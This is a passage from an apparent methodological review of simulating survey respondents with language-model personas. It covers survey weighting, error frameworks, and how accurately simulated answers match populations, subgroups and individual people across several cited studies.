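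Differences between countries can be far larger. If a survey interviews 1,200 people in each of two countries, one with 1 million adults and the other with 100 million, each respondent stands for about 833 adults in the small country and about 83,333 in the large one. If a researcher pools the records without weights, each country supplies half the personas, although the small one has only about 1% of the adults. If the small country's personas give "yes" a probability of 80% and the large country's give it 20%, the unweighted estimate is 50%. The weighted estimate is 20.6%, which is correct for the combined population.

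Using equal numbers of personas per country can suit some purposes. *Answering the persona, not the person* used 500 personas from each of 28 European Social Survey countries, whatever their size. It compared each simulated answer with the real respondent's, and every pair can count the same for that purpose. The main comparison also came out the same way with the survey's post-stratification weights, which match a sample to known totals. But an unweighted average over those 14,000 personas does not represent the opinion of Europeans as a whole.

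Weighting also assumes that the people who answered resemble those in the same group who did not, which cannot be tested with the survey's own data. For example, doubling the weight of the young men who took part helps only if other young men think much as they do. Weighting also cannot add a group that had no respondents, because there are no answers to weight.

### What heavy weighting costs

Unequal weights make an estimate less certain, because a few respondents then determine much of the result. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

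$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2},$$

the number of equally weighted respondents that would give about the same precision. It equals the actual number when all weights are equal. The formula is an approximation that works best when the weights have little to do with the answers.

For the two countries, only the ratio of the weights matters, so one can use 1 and 100. The weights sum to 121,200 and their squares sum to 12,001,200, so the effective sample size is about 1,224. The 2,400 personas therefore give little more precision than the large country's 1,200 would alone. For a share near 50%, the margin of error rises from about 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points.

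Weights within a single country can also reduce the effective sample size. If 900 respondents have a weight of 1 and 100 have a weight of 5, the effective sample size is about 576 instead of 1,000. Survey statisticians sometimes cap the largest weights to limit this loss, but capping lets some of the original bias back in. Large weights also call for caution with personas because a model's mistake about a respondent with a weight of 5 counts five times as much as the same mistake about one with a weight of 1.

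Lam and colleagues ran the model thirty times per person, which averages out the model's randomness but does not add people to the sample. The sampling error is still at least as large as for a sample of 2,012 Singaporeans.

Short personas also limit how many different people a panel can describe. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) studies panels of personas with only four attributes. Two sexes, six age bands, four levels of education and five regions, for example, allow only 240 different descriptions. A set of 5,000 such personas gives a model no more information than the number of respondents in each group.

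Simulated answers can add some precision to a survey if a researcher uses them alongside real ones. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, predict an answer for everyone in a large census file, average the predictions, and correct that average using the predictions' average error on the survey's own respondents. This correction means the predictions do not need to be unbiased. In the simplest case, the effective sample size rises from $n$ to about $n/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain.

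In tests of this method on 83 outcomes from the General Social Survey and a US health survey, statistical models trained on survey data raised the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, so 1,000 interviews gave the precision of 1,070 to 1,120. Language models gave smaller gains. These gains are useful because interviews are expensive, but they are far too small for the models to replace respondents. The method also does not fix coverage or nonresponse, because it requires the weighted survey and the census file to represent the same population.

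### Assigning each error to a stage

Survey methodologists group all these problems under total survey error, a framework that separates errors in who takes part from errors in what they answer. *Linking Administrative Data* (2017) examines each step of a survey, from drawing up the list to computing the estimates, because each can introduce errors. It notes that in many surveys the questionnaire, the fieldwork and the adjustment for nonresponse contribute more error than sampling, although the media concentrate on sampling error.

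The framework has moved to other kinds of data before. *TED-On* (2019) adapted it to traces of behaviour on online platforms. Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) have now adapted it to simulated respondents in *Total simulated survey error*, which assigns each error to a stage of a study's design. Applied to survey personas, such a division might look like this:

| Stage | Possible error | Consequence |
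|---|---|---|
| Drawing the survey's sample | Some people are not on the list | Nobody can supply their persona |
| Fieldwork | People decline or misreport | The personas have the wrong mix of opinions or false details |
| Selecting records | The researcher drops incomplete ones | People who keep things private disappear |
| Writing the persona | A template turns a blank into a "no" | The persona holds an opinion that nobody gave |
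| Asking the model | The model favours option A | Answers depend on the order of the options |
| Combining the answers | The researcher ignores the weights | Small countries count too much |

Such a table is mainly useful for finding the source of an error. If simulated Germans are too interested in politics, the cause might be the survey, the template or the model, and each needs a different remedy. Researchers can test the survey by comparing the weighted human answers with an official figure. They can then test the template and model together by comparing the model's answers with those of the same respondents. Comparing only the simulated answers with an election result doesn't separate survey errors from later ones, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

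Rothschild and colleagues argue that data without any human respondents fall essentially outside the total survey error framework, because it is built around a human respondent. This objection is strong against personas that a model invents from nothing, because they have no sampling stage to examine. It is weaker against survey personas, which start from a real sample with a known design, even though their final answers are not human.

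### What researchers report about their personas

Many studies report too little for a reader to tell whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers published at leading AI and language-processing conferences between January 2023 and April 2025. Two researchers coded each paper. Twenty-seven papers (43%) targeted an undifferentiated "general population". Thirty mentioned no sociodemographic attributes of the personas in the main text, and only 22 explicitly discussed whether the personas were representative.

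Among papers that named attributes, gender was the most common, appearing in 25 papers, followed by age in 19. Economic status and disability appeared in five each. Twenty-one papers used an existing dataset such as PersonaChat unchanged, and another ten made only minor modifications. A gap in one popular dataset can therefore recur in many studies that seem independent.

Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist with six parts:

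- **Application:** which task and which field of use the study is about.
- **Population:** whom the personas represent, which attributes they include and what form they take.
- **Data source:** whether the data are new or reused, and how the researchers built the personas.
- **Ecological validity:** whether the personas match the relevant users, what evidence supports this, and whether the experiment resembles real use.
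- **Reproducibility:** whether the code, the full set of personas and adequate documentation are available.
- **Generalizability:** how results compare with baselines and across groups, and what the researchers disclose about funding, ethics, limitations and their own backgrounds.

The review searched for the word "persona" in titles and abstracts and left out preprints, workshop papers and most social science journals. It probably missed much of the work by political scientists, who tend to write about "silicon samples" and to name the survey they use. The percentages therefore describe AI research better than they describe survey simulation.

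For survey personas, the checklist also needs items on the response rate, the dates of fieldwork, the treatment of incomplete records and the use of weights. A researcher could report all four in a few sentences. The checklist's question about real use is harder to answer from a survey file. A careful researcher can show that a set of personas represents adults living in Germany in 2023, but the people who use a particular chatbot are a different population.

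## How well simulated answers match populations and groups

A set of personas can represent a country's adults well and still produce wrong results, because a model supplies the answers. Those answers can closely match the population as a whole but be far off for groups within it, so accuracy needs to be measured separately for the population and for its groups.

### Two measures of error

The total variation distance between two answer distributions is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one into the other. If a share $p_k$ of people and a share $q_k$ of simulated respondents choose option $k$, it is

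$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

Suppose 30% of people say divorce should be easier to obtain, 25% say it should stay as it is, and 45% say it should be more difficult, while simulated respondents split 20%, 15% and 65%. The gaps are 10, 10 and 20 points, which add up to 40, and the distance is half that sum, or 20%. Pollsters more often report the average gap per option, which here is 13.3 points. Errors from two studies therefore can't be compared without knowing which measure each study uses.

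The error in a group difference is the simulated difference minus the human one. The table continues the example by showing the percentage who want divorce to be more difficult, assuming that half the population is Republican and half is Democratic.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Everyone | Group difference | Error in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55 | 35 | 45 | 20 | |
| Model A | 85 | 45 | 65 | 40 | +20 |
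| Model B | 67 | 63 | 65 | 4 | −16 |
| Survey average for both groups | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 | −20 |

Models A and B give the same national result, but A doubles the difference between groups and B shrinks it to a fifth of its size. The baseline in the last row uses no model and is 10 points off for each group, whereas both models are 20 points off on average. A model that can't beat this baseline describes the groups no better than the national average does.

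Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, with groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for these groups were less accurate than even a simple baseline that gives every group the survey's average answer.

### National averages

Early results for whole populations looked better than that. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as respondents to the American National Election Studies and rate eleven social and political groups on a feeling thermometer, a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings were close to those in the 2016–2020 survey, but individual ratings varied far less than people's, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. These findings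 are dated because they concern a model from before 2025, but later studies have had to deal with both problems.

For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published on 30 September 2026, Aaron Smith and five colleagues at Pew built digital twins of members of Pew's panel from profile information. They drew one simulated answer per respondent and compared the resulting synthetic surveys with real polls. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly. Errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, and the results changed with the AI model. The simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

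An accurate national figure is weak evidence that the model is accurate for each group. If a group makes up a tenth of the population and the model is 20 points off for it, the error shifts the national figure by only 2 points.

Pew also looked separately at "timely and topical" questions, which is useful because a model's training text may include poll results on long-running questions but not on last week's news. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found a difference of this kind when it tested a system called THESEUS. The system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or lower-profile questions. Verasight is a polling firm that sells surveys of real people, so it profits if synthetic ones do badly.

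Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 barely reduced the error, from 6.8 to 6.7 points. One would expect this if the error comes from the model. Newer models and live news did not help in Verasight's tests either.

Pew is a nonprofit, but it too runs human polls, so it isn't neutral. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, says in its *Q&A* that Pew interviews only real people and that asking them is a core principle of polling. She also raises scientific objections, which are easier to test than this philosophical one. In earlier studies, some of them Pew's own, AI estimates tended to stereotype groups, represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understated disagreement.

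Rare combinations of attributes may be the hardest to simulate. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans, contrary to the hope that models would be most useful for hard-to-reach people. Changing the order of the facts in the persona, while keeping the same wording, could move a national estimate by ten points or more. The order is an arbitrary choice, and anyone who uses a single template can't tell from the result how much it affected the estimate.

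### What the persona adds

If simulated answers are inaccurate, researchers have to run the same model on the same questions without a persona to tell whether the persona made the answers worse or just didn't improve them. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using American records from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The personas contained up to eight attributes: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Two open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, each answered 31 questions for more than 2,300 people, answering each question once with a persona and once without.

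The table shows the percentage of simulated answers that match the respondent's own, and a second score that gives partial credit for close answers on ordered scales.

| | Exact matches, no persona | Exact matches, persona | Softer score, no persona | Softer score, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | | 0.537 | |
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% | 0.621 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% | 0.627 | 0.627 |

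Both models clearly did better than guessing. The persona made almost no difference to their overall results, and the small changes were not statistically significant. Results on most questions barely changed, but results on a few, such as confidence in the United Nations, changed a lot. The paper's abstract says that personas significantly degrade performance "in many cases", which is stronger than these overall figures suggest.

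The results for groups are mixed too. With a persona, Llama-2-13B's exact-match rate rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for people on low incomes and fell from 37.9% to 36.7% for those on middle incomes, leaving the two rates about equal. Qwen3-4B improved slightly more for Black respondents than for white ones. The largest shifts came in small groups, where results are more affected by chance.

Personas may still be useful. Without them, everyone in the sample gets the same prompt, so simulated groups can differ only by chance. A model without personas can still score well by giving everyone the most popular answer, because the test measures matches with individuals, not how accurately the model reproduces group differences. Both models are also weak by current standards, since Llama-2-13B dates from 2023 and Qwen3-4B is very small.

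*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a much larger study, used the European Social Survey to test which part of a persona affects how well simulated answers match human ones. Two models answered 42 questions on topics including trust, immigration and religion as 685 randomly chosen respondents per country. The main experiment alone involved 3.5 million attempted answers. For each question, the study averaged the answers in each country and correlated the simulated averages with the human ones across countries. The median correlation was −0.03 when the persona had no country label and 0.52 when it did.

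The first figure is unsurprising because age and schooling don't reveal whether someone lives in Denmark or Bulgaria. The second shows that the models' answers reflect some real differences between countries, though much less accurately than the survey does. Two random halves of the human sample agree at 0.98. Within countries, the simulated answers had almost no correlation with the answers of the people they were supposed to represent, which is the more damaging result. The study was large enough to detect a pooled correlation of just 0.02, so a small sample can't be the reason. A persona of this kind gives a model's estimate of a country's typical opinion, with little adjustment for the person described.

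This is label-following, with nationality as the label. It can produce a useful map of Europe and still fail within any one country, where researchers usually want to compare people by age or wealth.

### Exaggerated or flattened groups

Pew found that simulated respondents exaggerate group differences. Two months later, *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of how much demographic information simulated respondents need, found group differences only about a fifth as large as those among humans. In the example above, Pew's model would be A and the audit's would be B.

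Counting the other studies doesn't settle whether models understate or exaggerate differences between groups. More than one test by Verasight found the simulated differences too small. In the THESEUS test, the model pulled every group towards an even split, so its answers were off by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the whole population. Yet *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* is right to list both dangers.

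That 2026 paper distinguishes flattening a group from caricaturing it. A model could flatten a group on one question and caricature it on the next.

Ratto's results suggest that this happens. The three models understated or exaggerated differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely reproduced which groups differ most. On some questions they erased differences in people's reports of access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Pew and the audit could therefore both be right about the questions and models they used.

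The two studies used different questions. Pew tried to reproduce general opinion polls, including timely topics. The audit used two American surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity, and included only group differences that the human data supported. This restriction could make shrinkage easier to find, since it leaves out cases where a model invents a difference between groups that actually agree. This is conjecture, as neither study tested it.

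The inputs also differed. In the audit, the models received respondents' answers from the same survey as the test questions, and these probably contain much of the relevant information. According to the audit, a respondent's earlier answers may be less informative for questions asked later or never asked before, and the demographic profile may matter more. Label-following could then be stronger than the audit measured, which might help explain Pew's result.

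Another possible cause is how each study turns a model's probabilities into answers. Suppose a model gives "more difficult" a probability of 52% for every Republican and 48% for every Democrat. Averaging the probabilities gives a group difference of 4 points. Taking each persona's most likely answer instead gives a difference of 100 points, because all the Republicans choose "more difficult" and none of the Democrats do. According to the audit, drawing one answer per respondent, as Pew did, can turn a common attitude into a nearly unanimous one.

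Drawing one answer does not cause this by itself, because a large sample will still show about 52% and 48% if the software draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. The difference grows only if the draw favours the most likely answer, or if the model is already far too certain before the draw. There is some evidence that the method of asking matters. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites a finding by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto that models come closer to human distributions when they state percentages than when they generate answers one at a time. A model may therefore be able to describe a group's spread of opinion but fail to reproduce it when answering as its members.

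Asking a model for several answers in one text could also exaggerate group differences, because it may make the answers too consistent. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compared correlations between pairs of answers, such as trust in the police and happiness, in simulated and human data. The simulated correlation was stronger in 98.2% of 738 comparisons, although the comparisons were not independent. The paper measured correlations between answers rather than differences between groups, but both become too strong when a model represents people as types.

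No study has yet settled which of these explanations is right. Ratto found both compression and exaggeration in one study, so the method of asking is unlikely to be the only cause. The audit proposes measuring how much of the variation among people the profile explains for each question, and checking whether the models' errors vary with that amount. A simpler first step would be to run Pew's questions through the same model twice, once averaging probabilities and once drawing single answers.

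Exaggerated differences between groups are also compatible with Kennedy's point that AI understates disagreement. If 95% of simulated Republicans and 5% of simulated Democrats give the same answer, the simulation overstates the difference between the parties and understates the disagreement within each. A researcher who looked only at the national total of 50% would miss both errors.

### What rough answers are good for

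Many uses don't require exact percentages. A researcher may only want to know which countries are more favourable to something, or which of two messages is more persuasive. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared simulated and human averages across the 27 EU member states. On one outcome, the correlation was 0.727 for Gemini and 0.702 for Claude, although nobody had adjusted the models to match the countries' real averages.

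A correlation of about 0.7 means that the simulated averages account for roughly half of the variation between countries. That is enough to distinguish the top of a ranking from the bottom, but not to reliably order countries that are close together in it. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences between countries, so a model can flatten them and still get the ranking right. If three countries' true shares are 40%, 50% and 60% and the model gives 70%, 72% and 74%, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every share is too high and the differences are a fifth of their true size.

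Experiments offer stronger support. QUT, an Australian university, describes a study in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, who collected 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents along with the experimental messages and survey questions, and its predictions correlated strongly with the real results. An experiment measures the difference between responses to two versions of a message, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Current models may do better than GPT-4, which predates 2025.

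Models can be even less accurate and still be useful for pretesting. Stanford (2025) lists pretesting uses such as testing assumptions cheaply, running pilot studies and estimating how many participants a study needs. A bad simulation at this stage wastes some time, but people still provide the final data. Estimating sample size is the riskiest of these uses because it depends on how much answers vary, and models often understate that variation. A study planned on simulated data could therefore have too few participants.

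Elections are a good test of the more ambitious claims, because they produce an official result that a model cannot have read in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports such a test on 14 competitive races. The firm again has a commercial interest, and it built the synthetic method it compared with polls. However, it fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election, so it could not tune them to the outcome.

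The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a table that estimates how many people have each combination of attributes. They had calibrated this table to the 2024 election and to Pew's figures on party identification. Each persona therefore represented a type of voter, not an individual survey respondent. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The table below compares the forecasts with polling averages from the same day. Errors are in the margin between the two parties, so an 8-point error means each party's share is off by about 4 points.

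| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls were slightly more accurate than the synthetic forecasts. Part of each method's error was an average lean across the races. Subtracting the square of that lean from the square of the typical error, then taking the square root, leaves about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 for the polls, so about half of the gap comes from the synthetic forecasts' stronger Republican lean. Fourteen races in a single year can't show that polls would always be more accurate, particularly as the election returns were still preliminary.

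The synthetic forecasts also got the direction of most group differences right, and they correlated at 0.79 with the groups' results in the CNN Voter Poll, but they made the differences too small. They were least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Argyle and colleagues also found that GPT-3 was less accurate for independents. Because the method averaged probabilities instead of drawing single answers, the understated differences fit the conjecture about Pew's exaggerated ones, though one study is weak support.

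An election is an easy case because the table is calibrated and voters face a well-known choice between two parties. Most survey questions have no recent official result to calibrate to, and party labels predict their answers less well.

### Correcting the answers with a small human sample

One response to these errors is to train the model on the groups it gets wrong. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this with three small open models and 63 kinds of persona from the United States, Poland and China. They trained the models on the five worst-matched kinds, using fewer than 1,200 examples. For the Polish model Bielik-11B, the training reduced the error by 16.8% and improved all five. But much of the error moved to personas the training hadn't targeted, and the list of worst-matched personas changed completely, from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

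The main alternative leaves the model unchanged and uses real answers to correct its average. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, and Wei and Zhu combine a survey with census data on the same principle. In an example from the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, a researcher has model predictions for 10,000 people and human answers from 100. The researcher also has the model predict the answers of those 100, and comparing the predictions with the real answers shows how far off the model is on average.

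With $N$ simulated answers $f_i$ and $n$ people whose real answers are $y_j$ and whose simulated answers are $f_j$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j).$$

Suppose 70% of the 10,000 simulated answers are "yes". Among the 100 people, 55% said yes, but the model predicted 65%. The model's estimate is 10 points too high for this group, so the corrected overall estimate is 60%. This is higher than the human sample's 55% because the model predicted a lower share of yes answers for these 100 people than for everyone else, which suggests that the sample happened to include too few people inclined to say yes.

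If the 100 people are a random sample of the same population, the correction removes the model's bias on average, however large it is. What remains is random error, with a variance of approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}.$$

Adding more simulated answers shrinks the first term, which soon becomes negligible. The second term depends on the number of people and how well the model predicts each of them, so a model that gets the average right but individuals wrong helps little.

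Digital twins often predict individuals poorly. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the average correlation between twins' answers and their human counterparts' answers was only 0.20 across 164 outcomes. If simulated answers ($f$) vary as much as human answers ($y$), a correlation of 0.20 makes $\operatorname{Var}(y-f)$ 1.6 times as large as $\operatorname{Var}(y)$. The corrected estimate from 100 people would then be about as precise as an ordinary survey of 62, so the researcher would get a more precise estimate by using the 100 human answers alone.

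A common refinement multiplies the simulated answers in the formula by a factor between 0 and 1, which reduces their influence when they predict poorly. With the best factor and a very large $N$, the gain follows the same formula as in Wei and Zhu's method, with the squared correlation between simulated and human answers as $R^2$. A correlation of 0.20 makes 100 interviews equivalent to 104, which is hardly worth the trouble, but a correlation of 0.50 makes them equivalent to 133 and could save a survey organisation a good deal of money.

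The method also requires human answers to the exact question under study, so it can't replace fieldwork on a new topic. Measuring differences between groups requires a separate correction for each group. A random sample of 100 contains about ten people from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and ten answers have a margin of error of about 30 points. For the groups that models misrepresent most, researchers would have to interview many more people, which would remove much of the saving.

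Human answers used to train a model cannot also be used to correct its estimates, because a model's error on its training examples is usually smaller than its error on new ones. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, study how best to divide a limited number of human answers between training and correction. Training can improve each prediction, whereas correction shifts the average without changing individual simulated answers.

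## How well a persona matches the person behind it

A poll needs only a corrected average. It is harder to build a digital twin, which has to match one particular person's answers, or a simulated population of believable people, whose opinions go together the way real people's do. Researchers may need such a population even if they have no interest in any one respondent.

### What 85% accuracy means

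People don't always repeat their own answers. A woman who rates her trust in others at 6 out of 10 in March may choose 5 in April without having changed her mind. It would be unfair to expect a twin to predict her answers better than she does herself, so researchers often report normalised accuracy:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{twin's accuracy}}{\text{person's own consistency on a retest}}$$

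If the twin matches 68% of her answers and she repeats 80% of them on a retest, its normalised accuracy is 85%.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported that figure in the best-known study of digital twins. They built twins of more than 1,000 Americans from transcripts of two-hour interviews, then had the twins answer the General Social Survey. A second project, Twin-2K-500, built twins of over 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. These twins were 72% accurate on other questions, or 88% after normalisation, which implies that people's own answers were about 82% consistent.

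Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. The 1,784 people who returned and their twins answered the same questions, and the twins' answers correlated with the people's at only 0.20 on average. The table shows how much the personal record contributed. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83.

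| What the model gets | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 background attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers have an accuracy of 0.629, and a model given no information about the person scores 0.734. Giving the model the full record adds 0.014. Dividing by people's own consistency would raise all four accuracy figures by the same factor, including the one for random answers. A normalised accuracy of 85% is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a model given no information about the person.

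The two studies also computed correlations in different directions, as Peng and colleagues point out. Park and colleagues correlated one person's answers with those of the twin across many questions. If everyone rates the importance of family at about 9 and their fondness for taxes at about 3, a model that answers 9 and 3 for everybody will correlate almost perfectly with each person, even though those answers don't distinguish one person from another. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and correlated across people, which tests, for example, whether the twins of more trusting people are also more trusting. A firm that wants to know who is likely to buy something needs the correlation across people.

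Park and colleagues also used questions from the General Social Survey, whose results were probably in the models' training data, while Peng and colleagues used many new questions and experiments. Park and colleagues' data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlap with the test questions. Inconsistent answers from respondents explain little of the low correlation. If 70% of the variation in people's answers were stable and the rest noise, a perfect twin would still reach a correlation of about 0.84, the square root of 0.7.

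Using the full record instead of background attributes alone raises the correlation by a third but leaves accuracy almost unchanged. This is possible because correlation can improve without any answer getting closer to the true one. For example, two people with the same background might rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Personas built from background alone might both answer 3, while personas built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full record puts the two people in the right order.

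The tests used GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025. Switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were closer to a persona with the 14 background attributes than to the person they were meant to match. As a share of the answer scale, the average twin was 0.132 away from that persona, 0.175 away from the model without a persona, and 0.252 away from its own human. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

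Other errors had a consistent direction. The twins' answers showed more trust in people than those of the people they were modeled on, and less concern about algorithmic hiring and targeted advertising. The twins also got perfect scores on factual questions that many people got wrong. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a famous experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the famous experiment's published result was in the training text.

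### Over-determination

A twin can fail because the record lacks the relevant information or because the model misuses the information in the record. *Answering the persona, not the person*, by Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès, helps to separate these two causes. Suchecki and Florès gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the personas of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries. Each persona listed the person's country, nine facts such as age, schooling and health, and the person's own ratings of 21 values, such as following traditions or caring for nature. The models answered 15 attitude questions, one per prompt.

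The researchers then fitted the same kind of regression to the people's answers and to each model's, using the 31 attributes in the persona as predictors. If a model behaved like a person drawn at random from everyone who fits the description, the attributes should predict its answers about as well as they predict people's. To put all three on one scale, Suchecki and Florès measured

$$\text{explained variance} = R^2 \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{simulated answers})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{human answers})},$$

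where $R^2$ is again the explained share of the variation, measured on people outside the data to which the researchers fitted the regression. A value of 1 equals all the variation among people.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

The attributes in a persona explain 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in real people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Both models' answers are over-determined, meaning that they depend more on these attributes than people's answers do.

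Over-determination and a narrow spread are different faults, although they often occur together. Gemini's answers varied almost as much as people's overall, and on six of the 15 questions they varied more. On whether obedience is among the most important things for children to learn, differences between personas alone made each model's answers vary more than people's answers did in total. On interest in politics, by contrast, GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 89% of the personas, compared with 33% of people, so there was little variation of any kind.

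Part of the gap could come from noise in the human answers, which no regression can predict. But Suchecki and Florès calculated that noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in people's answers to a typical question to fully explain why those answers are less predictable than GPT-5-mini's. Survey answers are unlikely to be that noisy.

The models also gave persona attributes different weights than people's answers did. On personal responsibility to reduce climate change, the rating for "caring for nature" accounted for 62% of the variation the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, against 25% in people's. Across all questions, the respondent's country accounted for 32% of the explained variation among people but only 9% in GPT-5-mini. The models gave the most weight to the attribute closest in meaning to the question, while people's answers depended more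 on where they live, which has no obvious connection to the question's wording.

This seems to conflict with the other large study of the same survey, in which simulated answers followed the country label and little else. One possible explanation is that a model uses the country when the persona contains nothing closer to the question, and a persona with 21 value ratings nearly always contains one that resembles the question. Suchecki and Florès also always placed the values directly before the question, which may have strengthened the effect.

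The correlation between the persona's answers and those of the matched person was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression trained on other people's answers reached 0.44 with the same 31 attributes. The attributes therefore contain more information about the person than the models used, although even the regression's predictions were far from matching the person's answers.

### Right about the group, wrong about the person

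One can write a person's answer as

$$y_i = f(x_i) + e_i,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the average answer of everyone with persona $x_i$ and $e_i$ is how far this person departs from it. Suppose ten women fit Carol's persona, and five of them rate their trust in others at 3 and five at 7. A model that answers 5 for each of them has the group's average exactly right and is 2 points off for every single woman.

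Across the whole population, too, the departures cancel out, so a model that always answered $f(x_i)$ would reproduce the national average and the average of every group that the persona defines. But its answers would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.192}$, or about 0.44, with those of individuals, because the persona explains 19.2% of the variation among people. It would also get the answer distribution wrong, since nobody in the simulated group would choose 3 or 7. The model would be least accurate for the people furthest from their group's average.

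The two models only partly fit this description. Suchecki and Florès used the regression's prediction as an estimate of $f(x_i)$. The models' answers correlated with that prediction at 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.44 for people's own answers, so by this measure the models were closer to the typical answer than real people were. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the models, because any answer that depends mainly on the persona has an advantage over answers that contain $e_i$.

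The models' averages were also off, by 0.44 and 0.50 standard deviations of the human answers on a typical question. Simulated respondents were more interested in politics than real ones, felt more responsible for the climate and were less willing to put obedience first. Before the researchers removed these differences in averages, Gemini's answers were slightly further from the estimated typical answer than people's were, and GPT-5-mini's were only slightly closer. Afterwards, the average squared distance was 27% smaller than people's for Gemini and 46% smaller for GPT-5-mini. Such a model gives good totals only after someone corrects its averages with real data.

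A longer persona could capture the part of $e_i$ that reflects lasting traits missing from the record. But $e_i$ also reflects mood, recent events and the situation in which a person answers. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that personas with fixed traits cannot reproduce the part of behaviour that is specific to people and their circumstances, however long the description or large the model. They prove this under two assumptions and base the argument on three decades of personality research. This limit probably matters less for surveys, where everyone is in much the same situation, than for simulated users, whose behaviour in a conversation may depend heavily on what has just happened to them.

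### Asking again and hiding attributes

An easy remedy would be to ask the model each question several times and use the variation between its answers. Suchecki and Florès put the 15 questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas. Two answers from the same persona to the same question were identical 70.5% of the time. The variation between repeats measured 0.098 on the scale of the table above, which is 12% of the 0.808 of variation among people that the persona does not explain.

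Even if the model's answers had varied more, the variation would have been of the wrong kind. A woman who is more trusting than others like her will probably still be so next month, but when the model answers 6 in one run and 5 in the next, that difference does not carry over to the next prompt.

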